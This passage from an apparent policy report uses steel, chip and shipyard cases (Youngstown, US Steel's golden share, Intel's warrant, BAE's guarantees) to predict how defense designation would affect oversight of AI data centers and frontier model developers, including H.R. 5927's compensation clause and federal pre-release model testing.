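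- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on his own constitutional authority. Jackson called this area a "zone of twilight", where the answer is likely to depend on events.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its lowest, and he keeps only what the Constitution gives him and Congress cannot take away.

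Jackson placed the seizure in the last group. Congress had written laws on when the government could take over property, and Truman had followed none of them.

The workers walked out on the day of the ruling and stayed out for weeks, until the union got a raise and the companies got a larger price increase. Most steel production stopped. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett said that no enemy could have crippled American production so badly. He was not a neutral judge, since he belonged to the administration that had lost the case, and the army in Korea kept fighting throughout the strike. Civilian factories felt much of the shortage, as would be expected when military orders have first claim on the available steel. The strike showed that priority orders can put the Navy first in line for steel but cannot produce any while the mills are shut.

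Truman's problem was also easier than the ones that followed. The steel companies wanted to run their mills, so the plants were sure to reopen once the two sides agreed on money. But when an owner wants to leave the business, a government that takes over the plant also takes on its losses.

Under Jackson's test, a president who wants to keep a plant open is safest with a statute. In Britain, Parliament passed a law in 2025 that let ministers direct the Scunthorpe steelworks. American officials have lately preferred contracts. A company that has agreed to give the president a veto would struggle to call that veto a seizure, and a judge has less reason to ask what Congress intended.

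### The golden share in US Steel

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, needed the president's approval to buy US Steel because the Defense Production Act lets him block foreign takeovers. Trump approved the $14 billion deal in June 2025 on conditions that included giving the government a golden share. S&P Global (2025) reported that this was a single preferred share, that the government also received the right to appoint a director, and that Nippon would invest nearly $11 billion in US Steel by 2028.

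The share gives the president a say over closing or idling plants, moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh and changing the company's name. *Granite City Works must remain open and other terms* (Ritenbaugh 2025) reported that Nippon could not close or sell the Granite City Works in Illinois for two years without Trump's approval. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the terms in public, he made an exception for ordinary temporary idling, such as for safety or upgrades.

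The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* pointed out that the company's charter requires the written consent of Trump or his chosen representative while he is president, and that the power passes to federal agencies afterwards. Trump wrote in a presidential memorandum that the share let him "ensure the company continues operating its United States-based production facilities". He gave the consent power to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce.

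The first test of the deal came within three months, when US Steel told workers at Granite City that the plant would stop processing steel in November 2025 but that they would still be paid. The mill was then rolling slabs made at other US Steel plants. The company may have planned to keep paying the workers so that it could comply with the deal while saving the cost of running the mill.

Lutnick called U. S. Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, and told him that the administration would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Fortune (2025), citing Wall Street Journal reporting. In a television interview, Lutnick called paying people at a plant that was not operating "nonsense". On September 19 the company reversed its decision and would now send slabs to Granite City "indefinitely", according to *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite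 City Shutdown* (2025), a notice from AIST, a steel engineers' association.

The White House said in a statement quoted in Value the Markets' *The White House says it blocked US Steel's decision* that the administration had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The threat worked without Trump having to refuse consent in writing, give reasons or show that the military needed the steel. The government did not have to pay for the mill's output, and any loss from rolling slabs that the company had not wanted to roll fell on Nippon.

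In December 2025 US Steel announced that it would also restart one of Granite City's blast furnaces. The press release, listed in U. S. Steel's *Newsroom*, attributed the decision to customer demand and business planning, though the company had little reason to say there that it was acting under pressure. Supporters of the veto can fairly say that it kept a mill running that customers needed again within three months. But Trump had also raised tariffs on foreign steel that year, which pushed buyers toward American mills, and US Steel might have restarted the plant without any call from Washington.

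The veto may also affect wage negotiations. US Steel's union contract was due for renegotiation in 2026. A steelmaker that asks for lower wages usually hints that a weak plant may otherwise close, but the union at Granite City had less reason to believe such a threat than a union at a mill not covered by a veto.

### What it would cost Intel to sell its factories

An owner can also leave a business by selling it. Intel designs computer chips, makes them in its own factories, and wants to make chips for other companies too. The manufacturing business, which Intel calls its foundry, has lost a great deal of money, and some investors wanted Intel to sell it or split it off. TrendForce (2025), summarizing a Financial Times report, said the government's investment in Intel in August 2025 was meant to prevent this.

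Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice filed with the securities regulator, reports that the government agreed to pay Intel about $8.87 billion it had already promised. Of this, $5.695 billion came from a CHIPS Act grant and $3.175 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at an average price of $20.47. Intel placed 158.7 million of them in escrow, where a third party holds them until the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. If the government never makes all of those payments, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the shares left in escrow.

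The government promised to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on the matters the government would care about most. It can vote as it likes on anything that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

The penalty for selling the factories is a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It would pay less than the shares are worth, and the difference would come from the other shareholders, whose stakes in the company would shrink. The approximate cost is

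*warrant shares × (market price − exercise price)*

Intel closed at $63.06 on December 3, 2026, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). At that price, the penalty is 240.5 million × ($63.06 − $20), or about $10.4 billion. By midday on December 4, the price had dropped to $59.70, which reduced the penalty by about $800 million.

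The simple formula slightly overstates the loss. Issuing the new shares would lower the share price, so the government would gain about 5 percent less than the formula gives. As a shareholder, the government would bear almost a tenth of the loss, and the other shareholders would lose about $9 billion. A sale of the factories would therefore have to make Intel's remaining business more valuable by at least that much before those shareholders gained.

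The penalty and the value of the government's stake both rise and fall with the share price. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) gives the June and November prices, and the other figures follow from the share counts.

| Date | Intel share price | Value of the government's 433.3 million shares | Approximate cost of triggering the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
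| June 22, 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $29.1 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $8.7 billion |
| December 3, 2026 | $63.06 | $27.3 billion | $10.4 billion |
| If the price fell to $20 | $20.00 | $8.7 billion | $0 |

The last row shows a weakness in the design. The warrant makes a sale most expensive when Intel is thriving and has little reason to sell. Its directors would be most tempted to get rid of the factories if the company were in serious trouble and its shares fell below $20, but then the government would have no reason to exercise the warrant and the penalty would disappear.

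The warrant also covers only ownership. Intel could close factories, cancel new ones or shrink the whole business without triggering it, as long as it kept 51 percent of what was left. The agreement released Intel from most of its obligations under the original grant, which had tied the money to progress on building plants. The golden share in US Steel protects capacity much more strictly, since it covers the idling of a single mill.

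Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said Intel was unlikely to let its share of the foundry fall below half, so the warrant would probably "expire worthless" (Cherney, *Intel has received the $5.7 billion under Trump investment deal, CFO says*). The penalty may be deterring a sale, or Intel may never have intended to sell. But Intel warned in a filing that the government's stake, its votes and its power over the laws that affect Intel might limit deals that would benefit shareholders.

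### How Intel came to agree

Early in August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on August 11, and the two sides announced the deal on August 22. Court papers that became public in November 2026 show what happened in between. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes them, drawing on reporting by WIRED.

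David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Zinsner not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. According to a summary prepared for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for example with customers. The board's minutes describe the economic terms as unattractive. Two days later the directors approved the deal.

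Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. He filed the case on Intel's behalf in a Delaware state court, and it has since moved to federal court. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers answer that the directors did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grant money. The court was due to hear Intel's request to dismiss the case on December 10, 2026.

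The government's Intel shares are worth about three times what it paid in grants, although they lost more than half their value between June and December. Since late August 2026, the government has been free to sell the shares it has received, but only through large public offerings. If it sold them, it would lose its votes but keep the warrant, so Intel would still face a penalty for leaving the foundry business.

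Congress may limit such stakes, but probably not the one in Intel. Gillman explains in *House Defense Production Act Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* that the 15 percent cap in H.R. 7688 applies only to shares bought with DPA money, and the money for the Intel shares came from the CHIPS Act.

### Guaranteed work for British shipyards

Britain paid openly to keep its warship yards in business. Gordon Brown's government signed a long-term agreement with BAE Systems, which built most of the Royal Navy's large ships. The defense ministry guaranteed BAE a minimum amount of shipbuilding and repair work each year and agreed to pay even if it did not order enough ships. It also took on much of the cost of closing any yard the country no longer needed. BAE promised to make its yards more efficient.

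A guarantee like this changes what later decisions cost a government. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry has promised a yard £100 million of work a year but needs only £60 million. It will pay the £100 million either way, so an extra patrol ship that takes £40 million of the yard's time adds only the cost of the steel, engines and other parts the yard has to buy.

The same reasoning made it hard to cancel the two large aircraft carriers that Brown's government had ordered. Suppose a carrier needs another £1 billion to finish. Cancelling it would save that £1 billion, but the ministry might owe suppliers £300 million for broken contracts and the yard £800 million for promised work it would no longer get. Cancelling would then cost £100 million more than finishing.

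David Cameron, who succeeded Brown and was looking for savings, told Parliament that under the contracts, cancelling the second carrier would cost more than building it. He relied partly on a letter from BAE, the company with the most to lose from cancellation. The comparison also left out the cost of crewing, repairing and equipping the carrier over the next few decades, so the full saving from cancelling it was larger than the saving on construction.

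The agreement did not stop BAE from later ending shipbuilding at Portsmouth, on England's south coast, and concentrating the work in Glasgow. The ministry accepted the cost of the reorganization and ordered new patrol ships to keep the Glasgow yards busy until work started on the next frigates. Ministers said the alternative was to pay for idle workers. Critics in Portsmouth accused the government of sparing Glasgow because Scotland was preparing to vote on independence. Ministers and BAE replied that Glasgow was the better place to build frigates.

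Portsmouth's shipyard is the only plant in these cases that closed, although repair work on the navy's ships continued there. The agreement had set out in advance who would pay for a closure, which allowed the company to shut the building halls without defying its customer. Granite City's owner has no such terms and can only ask for consent.

### Lost skills and failing plants

Defenders of all these arrangements argue that a closed plant is hard to replace because, although the machines can be bought again, the workforce scatters and much of what it knew was never written down. After a long gap in orders, BAE's British yard at Barrow-in-Furness had lost so many experienced designers and builders that its next attack submarine, the Astute, ran years late, and the yard brought in help from the American builder Electric Boat. American submarine yards are also late despite steady orders, so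 gaps do not explain every delay. But the risk of losing skilled workers explains why the navies of both countries worry about leaving a yard without orders.

Equipment can also be a reason to prevent a closure. If a blast furnace cools without careful preparation, the owner may have to rebuild much of it, which is why Parliament acted so quickly at Scunthorpe. But companies routinely idle furnaces in a controlled way and restart them later, as US Steel planned to do at Granite City. The case for preventing a shutdown is therefore much stronger when it is abrupt than when it is planned.

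The skills argument also fits some plants better than others. Very few people can weld a submarine's hull, and only two American yards employ them. Many American mills can roll ordinary steel slabs, so if Granite City stopped, customers could buy from another mill and the workers' skills would survive elsewhere, though that would not help the town. Intel is somewhere in between, because it has American rivals in chip design, but no other American-owned company makes advanced processors in its own factories at a similar scale.

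Critics object that a plant which cannot close has less reason to improve. A company normally decides every few years whether to invest in a weak plant, based partly on what it would save by closing it. If the owner cannot close the plant, it may spend as little as possible until the restriction ends. Maintenance is an obvious place to cut, because the damage from skipping it may not appear for years. A restriction meant to protect production could therefore make a plant more dangerous.

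US Steel's record does not yet show whether the golden share will lead the company to neglect its old plants. The explosion at Clairton came less than two months after the share took effect, too soon for the share to have changed how the plant maintained its valves. Nippon has also promised large investments, which would counter the incentive for neglect if it keeps the promise.

The golden share also changes the regulator's position, although it binds US Steel and not Allegheny County. If the county ordered the company to idle ovens, US Steel could reply that the order conflicts with the president's wish to keep its plants running, and the county would then be arguing with Washington as well as with the company. Much depends on how federal officials read Lutnick's exception for safety. Under a broad reading, the county's order gives the company a good reason to stop, but under a narrow one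 the company may feel safer paying the county's fines.

Intel's critics similarly worried in 2025 that the deal would tie the company to a business that drained money from its better ones. Intel's data center revenue rose 78 percent in its latest reported quarter, but that revenue comes mostly from chips Intel designs, so it is weak evidence of whether the factories can win outside customers. An order from Tesla, which has reportedly discussed having Intel make its AI chips, would be better evidence.

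### What is an open plant worth?

As a rough calculation, keeping open a plant that would otherwise close is worthwhile if *c* is less than *p* × *R*, where *c* is the yearly cost of keeping it, *p* is the chance in any year that the country will urgently need it, and *R* is the extra cost of having to rebuild it then, including the harm done by the delay. The two sides would have to agree on these three values. If a plant loses $50 million a year and the chance of needing it is 2 percent a year, the subsidy is worthwhile only if rebuilding would cost more than $2.5 billion extra. With a 10 percent chance, the threshold falls to $500 million.

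*p* is hard to measure because it depends on the chance of war. The other two figures can be obtained. Companies know what their weak plants lose, and a government could require any owner asking to close a strategic plant to hand over its accounts. US Steel had presumably calculated what it would save by stopping production at Granite City, and that figure would show what the September phone call cost.

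Plants that closed and later reopened could provide evidence of the cost of rebuilding. Shipyards are the best source because navies count the labor hours for each vessel. If yards needed far more hours per ship after a long gap than before it, and took many ships to recover, the defenders of guaranteed work would be right that gaps erode skills. The study should include yards that resumed work without much trouble, since they get less attention than the Astute did. It should also separate the effects of a gap from those of a new design, because a yard that has waited years for an order usually gets a more complicated ship to build.

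To measure the effect on safety, a study could compare plants that their owners cannot close with similar plants that they can. It could track injury rates, maintenance spending and breakdowns at US Steel's mills and at those of Cleveland-Cliffs, its main American rival in blast-furnace steel, for several years before and after June 2025. If the critics are right, maintenance spending should fall first and injuries should rise later. The study would have to allow for Nippon's spending, which might hide the effect of the veto at the plants that receive the money.

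The Commerce Department could also publish each request to close or idle a plant, along with its decision and reasons. Only the Granite City case is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the golden share mostly stops bad closures, mostly delays sensible ones, or discourages the company from asking.

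## What the cases predict for AI data centers and chips

The United States has not declared AI data centers part of its defense industrial base. But since July 2025 it has given them several of the benefits that designation brought to steel mills, chip plants and shipyards, including easier federal permits and the use of defense powers to expand their power supply. A bill in the House of Representatives would go much further. The earlier cases suggest what would happen to oversight if compute (the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models) were fully included in that base.

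### What data centers already have

President Trump's permitting order of July 23, 2025, covers data centers and the transmission lines, gas pipelines, turbines, semiconductors and networking equipment they depend on, so a chip plant can qualify for the same help as a data center. Some of the help is procedural. Agencies are to hold a single consultation on how ten years of common construction work would affect endangered species, and the Army is to consider a standing permit for work in wetlands.

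The order also directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land, and the Secretary of Defense to lease land on military bases when he thinks it desirable. The Energy Department had already asked companies in April 2025 about building AI infrastructure on its land, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The DPA has reached data centers indirectly, through their electricity. In the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), dated April 20, Trump found that the aging grid posed "an increasing threat to national defense" and that transformers, transmission lines and substations were essential to that defense. On the same day, in *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), he made a similar finding for large-scale energy infrastructure, including buying sites, getting permits and arranging early finance. Neither document mentions data centers,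 but a companion finding on coal refers to AI's power demands, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's briefing *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*.

A finding provides no money by itself. *Trump's DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists possible sources, including whatever remained of $1 billion that Congress appropriated in 2025 and the Pentagon's $30.4 billion request for fiscal 2027, nearly all of which depends on a separate budget bill. More officials have also gained the power to act. A September order lets the Interior and Energy departments use certain energy powers under the Act independently of each other, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

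### Leasing military land to avoid zoning

Anthropic published *Build AI in America* (2025), its plan for the largest data centers, two days before Trump signed the permitting order. Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. Training one leading model would by then take a site that draws 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Such a site could take two years to build, so the developer would need its permits by 2026. State and local zoning can take years, and Anthropic called it one of the most common reasons energy projects fail.

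Anthropic proposed that the government lease Defense and Energy department land to developers, who would then need a federal environmental review under NEPA instead of state and local land use permits. Anthropic called this "highly advantageous for builders" because the government can speed up its own reviews but has little power to speed up state and local permitting. It also suggested reviewing data centers as a category before developers chose sites, and writing broader national security exemptions. Finally, it wanted Congress to pass a narrow law modeled on the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted many chip plants from NEPA.

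The neighbors would lose the zoning hearing, where a county board can refuse the project. They would get a federal study instead, which can delay the project but rarely stop it. If Congress then passed the exemption, the neighbors would lose the study too. Anthropic recommended choosing sites that would do little harm to nearby communities, and charging developers instead of other customers for new transmission lines. But under its plan, federal officials would make those choices.

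Anthropic also expected federal land to shield projects from other state laws, but that protection would probably have gaps. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed California to require a permit from a company mining limestone in a national forest, and Anthropic assumed that state agencies would still handle air permits. The federal government has exclusive jurisdiction over some military bases, so a developer that wanted to avoid a hostile state's laws would have good reason to choose one of those bases over a national forest.

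### The argument over the infrastructure list

AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and experts disagree about adding it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates protection of the sectors, has proposed four tests for adding a sector. The assets must serve a common function, their disruption must do debilitating harm, existing rules must leave a gap, and the designation must bring some benefit.

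*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI passes all four tests. A handful of companies build the models that other industries rely on, so one flaw could spread widely. The group wants the President to create a sector that includes model developers, data centers, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It also wants Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards.

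Companies in a designated critical infrastructure sector can get free help with cyberattacks, security software and threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Two former officials it interviewed expect the government to cover frontier models eventually, but doubt that a new sector is the way to do it. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted a fight over which agency would lead. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk center, said the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they work.

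CISA is also shifting its focus away from sectors. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has said the agency is turning to the "crown jewels", the systems whose failure would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. In March, CyberScoop reported that he thinks the government should not stick rigidly to its list of lead agencies. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay 2026) reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller 2026) reports that the White House left CISA out of a new AI task force. A listing made now would put AI under an overstretched agency with little say in AI policy.

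Critics fear that the label would mainly help companies and federal police exchange information about people who oppose AI and data centers, as *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports. The claim rests on unnamed sources and is a forecast, since no such sector exists yet. But listed sectors do share threat information with the government, and telegraph and telephone companies shared information with it for a long time before outsiders learned what it contained. A rule that kept lawful protest out of threat reports would address much of the objection without weakening protection against hackers.

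### H.R. 5927, clause by clause

A listing would mostly add coordination. H.R. 5927, the *Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act*, would create a much fuller designation. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky introduced it in November 2025, and it remains in the House Financial Services Committee.

H.R. 5927 covers data centers that mainly train, develop or run AI and have a connected load of at least 50 megawatts, compared with the permitting order's threshold of 100 megawatts. The bill also covers power plants of 100 megawatts or more that have contracts to supply such data centers and can run at least 85 percent of the time. It excludes wind and solar power, even with batteries, but includes transmission lines and the coal mines, gas pipelines, oil wells and railways that supply the plants with fuel, all of which could therefore become critical AI infrastructure.

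The President could name any of these a priority national defense project by publishing a notice. The bill sets no test for the choice and does not require a finding, a hearing or a comment period. It would also add critical AI infrastructure to the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense.

**Permits.** Federal agencies would have to review a project simultaneously and finish within two years of a complete application, unless the President found extraordinary circumstances. If an agency missed a deadline without his approval, the delay would legally count as a failure to act, which a court can order the agency to remedy. The President could consult state, tribal and local authorities about the schedule but would not have to.

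**Disputes.** If federal agencies disagreed about the scope, timing or terms of a permit, the President would decide or delegate the decision to the Secretary of Defense. For example, if the EPA wanted limits on a data center's gas turbines that the Energy Department thought too strict, the Secretary could settle the matter, even if the military was renting computing at that site. AT&T's allies in the Pentagon had to persuade the Justice Department to go easy on the company, whereas this clause could let the Pentagon overrule a civilian regulator directly.

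**Lawsuits.** Anyone challenging a designation or a permit would have 60 days to sue, instead of the usual six years for suits against federal agencies. For a designation, the 60 days would start when the President made it, perhaps before residents had seen any plans. The federal appeals court in Washington would hear challenges to designations and have 60 days to rule. It could cancel a designation or permit only on "clear and convincing evidence" that it was unlawful. Ordinarily, a challenger need only show that an agency acted unlawfully or arbitrarily.

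Challenges to permits would go to the appeals court for the region where the project is located, but the provision setting the higher burden of proof names only the Washington court. A town in Ohio might therefore argue that the normal standard applies to a challenge in its own regional court.

The President could exempt a project from federal "emissions limitations or operational requirements" issued after its designation. He would have to publish determinations that national defense needed the project to keep operating and that the new rule would materially impair it. Unlike the coke producers' exemptions, this one would have no end date and no technology test. The phrase "operational requirements" also covers more than pollution. It could include a future federal rule on securing AI models or reporting dangerous training runs, if the rule governed how a data center operates.

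The government would owe a facility's owner or operator compensation if a change in federal law, regulation, agency order or permit conditions stopped the facility or materially impaired its operation for 180 consecutive days. Only facilities that had complied with the earlier federal rules would qualify. An independent appraiser would calculate the payment as the fall in the site's market value plus the net revenue reasonably expected from it. The money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund, if Congress had appropriated enough.

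Present law is much less generous. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes property, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

### What a federal halt would cost

The cost of the payment clause can be estimated for a hypothetical one-gigawatt data center, using round figures that do not describe any real company. In this example, the site cost $40 billion, with $28 billion spent on chips and other computing equipment and $12 billion on buildings, cooling and power connections. The equipment loses its value evenly over five years and the rest over twenty. The government halts the site when it is a year old and earning $9 billion a year after running costs, or about $25 million a day.

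For a halt that ends, the loss is the daily income times the number of days. For a permanent halt, the loss is the site's remaining value:

*equipment: $28 billion × 4/5 = $22.4 billion*

*buildings and connections: $12 billion × 19/20 = $11.4 billion*

That comes to $33.8 billion. The bill bars double recovery, so the owner should not also collect the lost income, which a buyer would already have counted in the price of the site.

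| Federal halt at the one-gigawatt site | Owner's loss | Payment due | Payment compared with $750 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 days, then restart | $4.4 billion | Nothing | None |
| 180 days, then restart | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 6 times |
| One year, then restart | $9.0 billion | $9.0 billion | 12 times |
| Permanent, equipment resold at half its value | $22.6 billion | $22.6 billion | 30 times |
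| Permanent, no buyer for anything | $33.8 billion | $33.8 billion | 45 times |

The DPA Fund may carry over at most $750 million from one fiscal year to the next. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cap excludes money that Congress appropriated during the year and money already committed, and any excess goes back to the Treasury. Money therefore cannot build up in the fund to cover a large claim. The full $750 million would cover about 30 days of income at this one site, and the $2 billion limit proposed in H.R. 7688 would cover about 81.

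Different assumptions would change the totals but probably not the conclusion. A 180-day halt would cost more than $750 million at any site that earned more than about $1.5 billion a year. Across many sites, the total would be much higher. Anthropic expected that training leading models would need at least 20 gigawatts by 2028. Halting that much capacity for 180 days would cost about $89 billion on these assumptions, almost three times the Pentagon's entire DPA request for fiscal 2027.

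### What the payment would do to a federal pause

If H.R. 5927 were in force in 2029 and officials concluded that a new kind of AI training was dangerous, they might want to order a halt to it while they worked out safeguards. They would have to consider the cost of compensation before most of the technical questions, and they would have a strong reason to lift the order by day 179, whether or not the safeguards were ready.

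They could also write the order more narrowly. If they banned only the dangerous training and let data centers keep serving customers with existing models, an owner would have a duty to limit its losses by renting out the chips for that work, so its claim might be small. But a narrow order would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing and not just whether the power was on. The clause would protect only the owner or operator of the site, so an AI developer that rented computing there would have no claim under it.

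An owner that had knowingly broken the law or been grossly negligent would get no compensation for the resulting losses. This exclusion would help a regulator responding to misconduct but not one that saw a danger no rule yet covered, so an early precautionary pause would be the most expensive kind.

The threat of payment would constrain agencies more than Congress. Lawmakers who ordered a pause by statute could repeal the clause in the same statute, though owners might sue over claims they already had. Congress could also keep the clause but decline to appropriate the money. The bill would waive the government's immunity from suit over the payment, so an unpaid owner could go to court, but the fund could pay only what lawmakers had provided. A decision on a claim might come as late as 21 months after a halt began, because an owner could file up to 270 days after the first 180 days of the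 halt, and the agency would have another 180 days to decide.

The clause excludes losses from "non-Federal actions or orders", so a state could still stop a data center without owing anything under the bill, and the federal government would not cover the losses. It also excludes voluntary closures, because otherwise an owner could shut an unprofitable site and claim compensation. If officials asked for a pause, a company that agreed would therefore have no claim. Its lawyers would probably advise it to wait for a formal order, which might give it a large claim.

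### New York's moratorium and the power bills in PJM

The coke and chip cases suggest that residents lose federal procedures while states and counties keep their own powers. New York tested this less than three months after the April findings on energy, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. According to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026), the order's stated purpose was to keep New Yorkers from paying for power lines and other infrastructure for customers that might never arrive.

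The prediction held, at least for private land. The April findings allow the government to buy, finance and subsidize equipment, but neither overrides a state's power over land or utilities. H.R. 5927 would not have changed this, because its deadlines and dispute process apply to federal agencies. A data center on a military base in New York would be a harder test, and Anthropic's proposal shows why a developer might want to build there.

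New York also had an advantage that many states lack, a grid operator that serves only one state. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power plants promise, up to three years ahead, to be available. Every winning plant in an area generally receives the same price, so a forecast of higher demand raises the cost of capacity that customers already needed.

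In PJM's auction for the 2027/2028 delivery year, the price reached the maximum allowed, $333.44 per megawatt per day. For about 134,500 megawatts, that comes to roughly $16.4 billion for the year. When PJM's independent market monitor reran the calculation without data centers in the demand forecast, the total fell by about $6.5 billion, or 39.6 percent. That difference is about $97 per person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

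About $6.2 billion of the difference came from forecasts of new demand, not from data centers already operating. Some of that demand may never appear. A developer may ask several utilities for power for the same project before choosing a site, and each request can enter a forecast. PJM now screens large requests for duplicates.

The monitor's estimate has two large qualifications. It mostly assumed that the supply of power would stay the same, although more plants would have lowered the price. The auction's price limits also affected the estimate in both directions. A minimum price limited how far the modeled cost could fall without data centers, and the monitor calculated that the auction would have cost about $26.3 billion without the price limits.

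An Ohio county that refuses a data center must still pay its share of the cost of data centers that PJM expects in Virginia. Federal regulators oversee the wholesale market, while states oversee most retail rates, and Sofi finds that no institution has authority over both. In March 2026 large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need, but no single regulator can enforce the whole pledge.

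Calling data centers a defense need would not settle who gets the electricity either. According to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited by Sofi, PJM's region has 31 percent of American steel capacity and half of aluminum capacity. Planned data centers there would need 48.5 gigawatts, about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. In a war, the mills and the data centers could both claim the same electricity for national defense.

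### Predictions for the four measures

Designation would probably reduce regulatory scrutiny of most data centers. At Electric Boat, the Navy had a supervisor's office in the yard and auditors checking the company's bills. Data centers that handle military work will also have security inspectors, but private customers account for most of the demand, and the military has little reason to inspect a site it does not use. Owners of those sites would get faster permits and perhaps exemptions from new rules without being audited by the military. This prediction would be wrong if Congress attached to the designation the security standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants.

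The effect on competition should be smaller for data centers than for submarines. Submarines have two suppliers and one American buyer, whereas data centers have many owners, and customers can move much of their work between sites. The government would rarely depend on a single data center as it depended on Electric Boat's unfinished submarines. But the size thresholds in H.R. 5927 and the July 2025 order favor large companies. A 40-megawatt data center would be too small to get help under either, while a company planning several gigawatts could get help with all of its capacity.

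Concentration is a greater risk in chips, because far fewer companies can make the most advanced ones. The Pentagon is now too small a customer to create rivals as it did in the 1960s, so the government would have to attach any conditions on chipmakers to subsidies, land or permits. If it gives those out without asking for a second supplier, it will probably strengthen the companies that already lead.

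Local accountability should survive best on private land and worst on military bases. Residents who lose federal review will turn to zoning boards, state permits and utility commissions, as New York's officials did. Where a grid crosses state lines, residents who block a project will still pay for projects elsewhere. The best early sign would be the share of new capacity that developers put on federal land. If that share rises fastest in states that restrict data centers, companies are using the land to avoid local control, not just to find space.

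Closing one data center should be easier than closing a steel mill. Operators can shift much of the work to other sites, and there is no furnace that a shutdown would ruin. Chips also age much faster than mills. On the earlier assumptions, the one-gigawatt site would be worth $15.2 billion after four years, less than half its value after one year, unless the owner bought new equipment. A veto over closure like the government's golden share in US Steel would therefore lose much of its use, because it could keep the site open but couldn't make the owner replace the chips. Officials could also set new conditions each time the chips are replaced, a chance they seldom get with a furnace that lasts for decades.

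Chip plants are closer to the steel and shipyard cases, since they are few, expensive and dependent on skilled workers who scatter when production stops. The government's warrant already penalizes Intel if it gives up control of its factories. Similar arrangements are likely if other chipmakers take federal money.

Stopping data centers in general would be much harder than closing any one of them, even without H.R. 5927. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding in the 1990s and have struggled to secure since. Power grids and communications networks increasingly use AI, while AI needs their electricity and data lines, and this dependence becomes more expensive to reverse each year. A government might then refuse to halt data centers because the water system needed them, even if the military did not.

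## What the cases predict for frontier model developers

Frontier model developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. One of them may be harder to replace than a data center, because it may for a few months sell something that nobody else can match, while a customer that loses one data center can usually rent space in another. No statute or presidential finding puts these developers as a group into the defense industrial base, but they have joined it individually through contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel one of them, Anthropic, as an essential supplier, and three days later it moved to exclude the company as a security risk.

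### Tests that only the government sees

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release and keep studying them afterwards. CAISI, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute, signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

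On June 2, President Trump signed an order giving a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which once ran Project SHAMROCK. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns one danger, a model's skill at breaking into computers. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of that skill and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. A developer can ask in advance whether its model will qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. For example, a company planning to give a model to selected banks on October 1 might give the agencies access on September 1.

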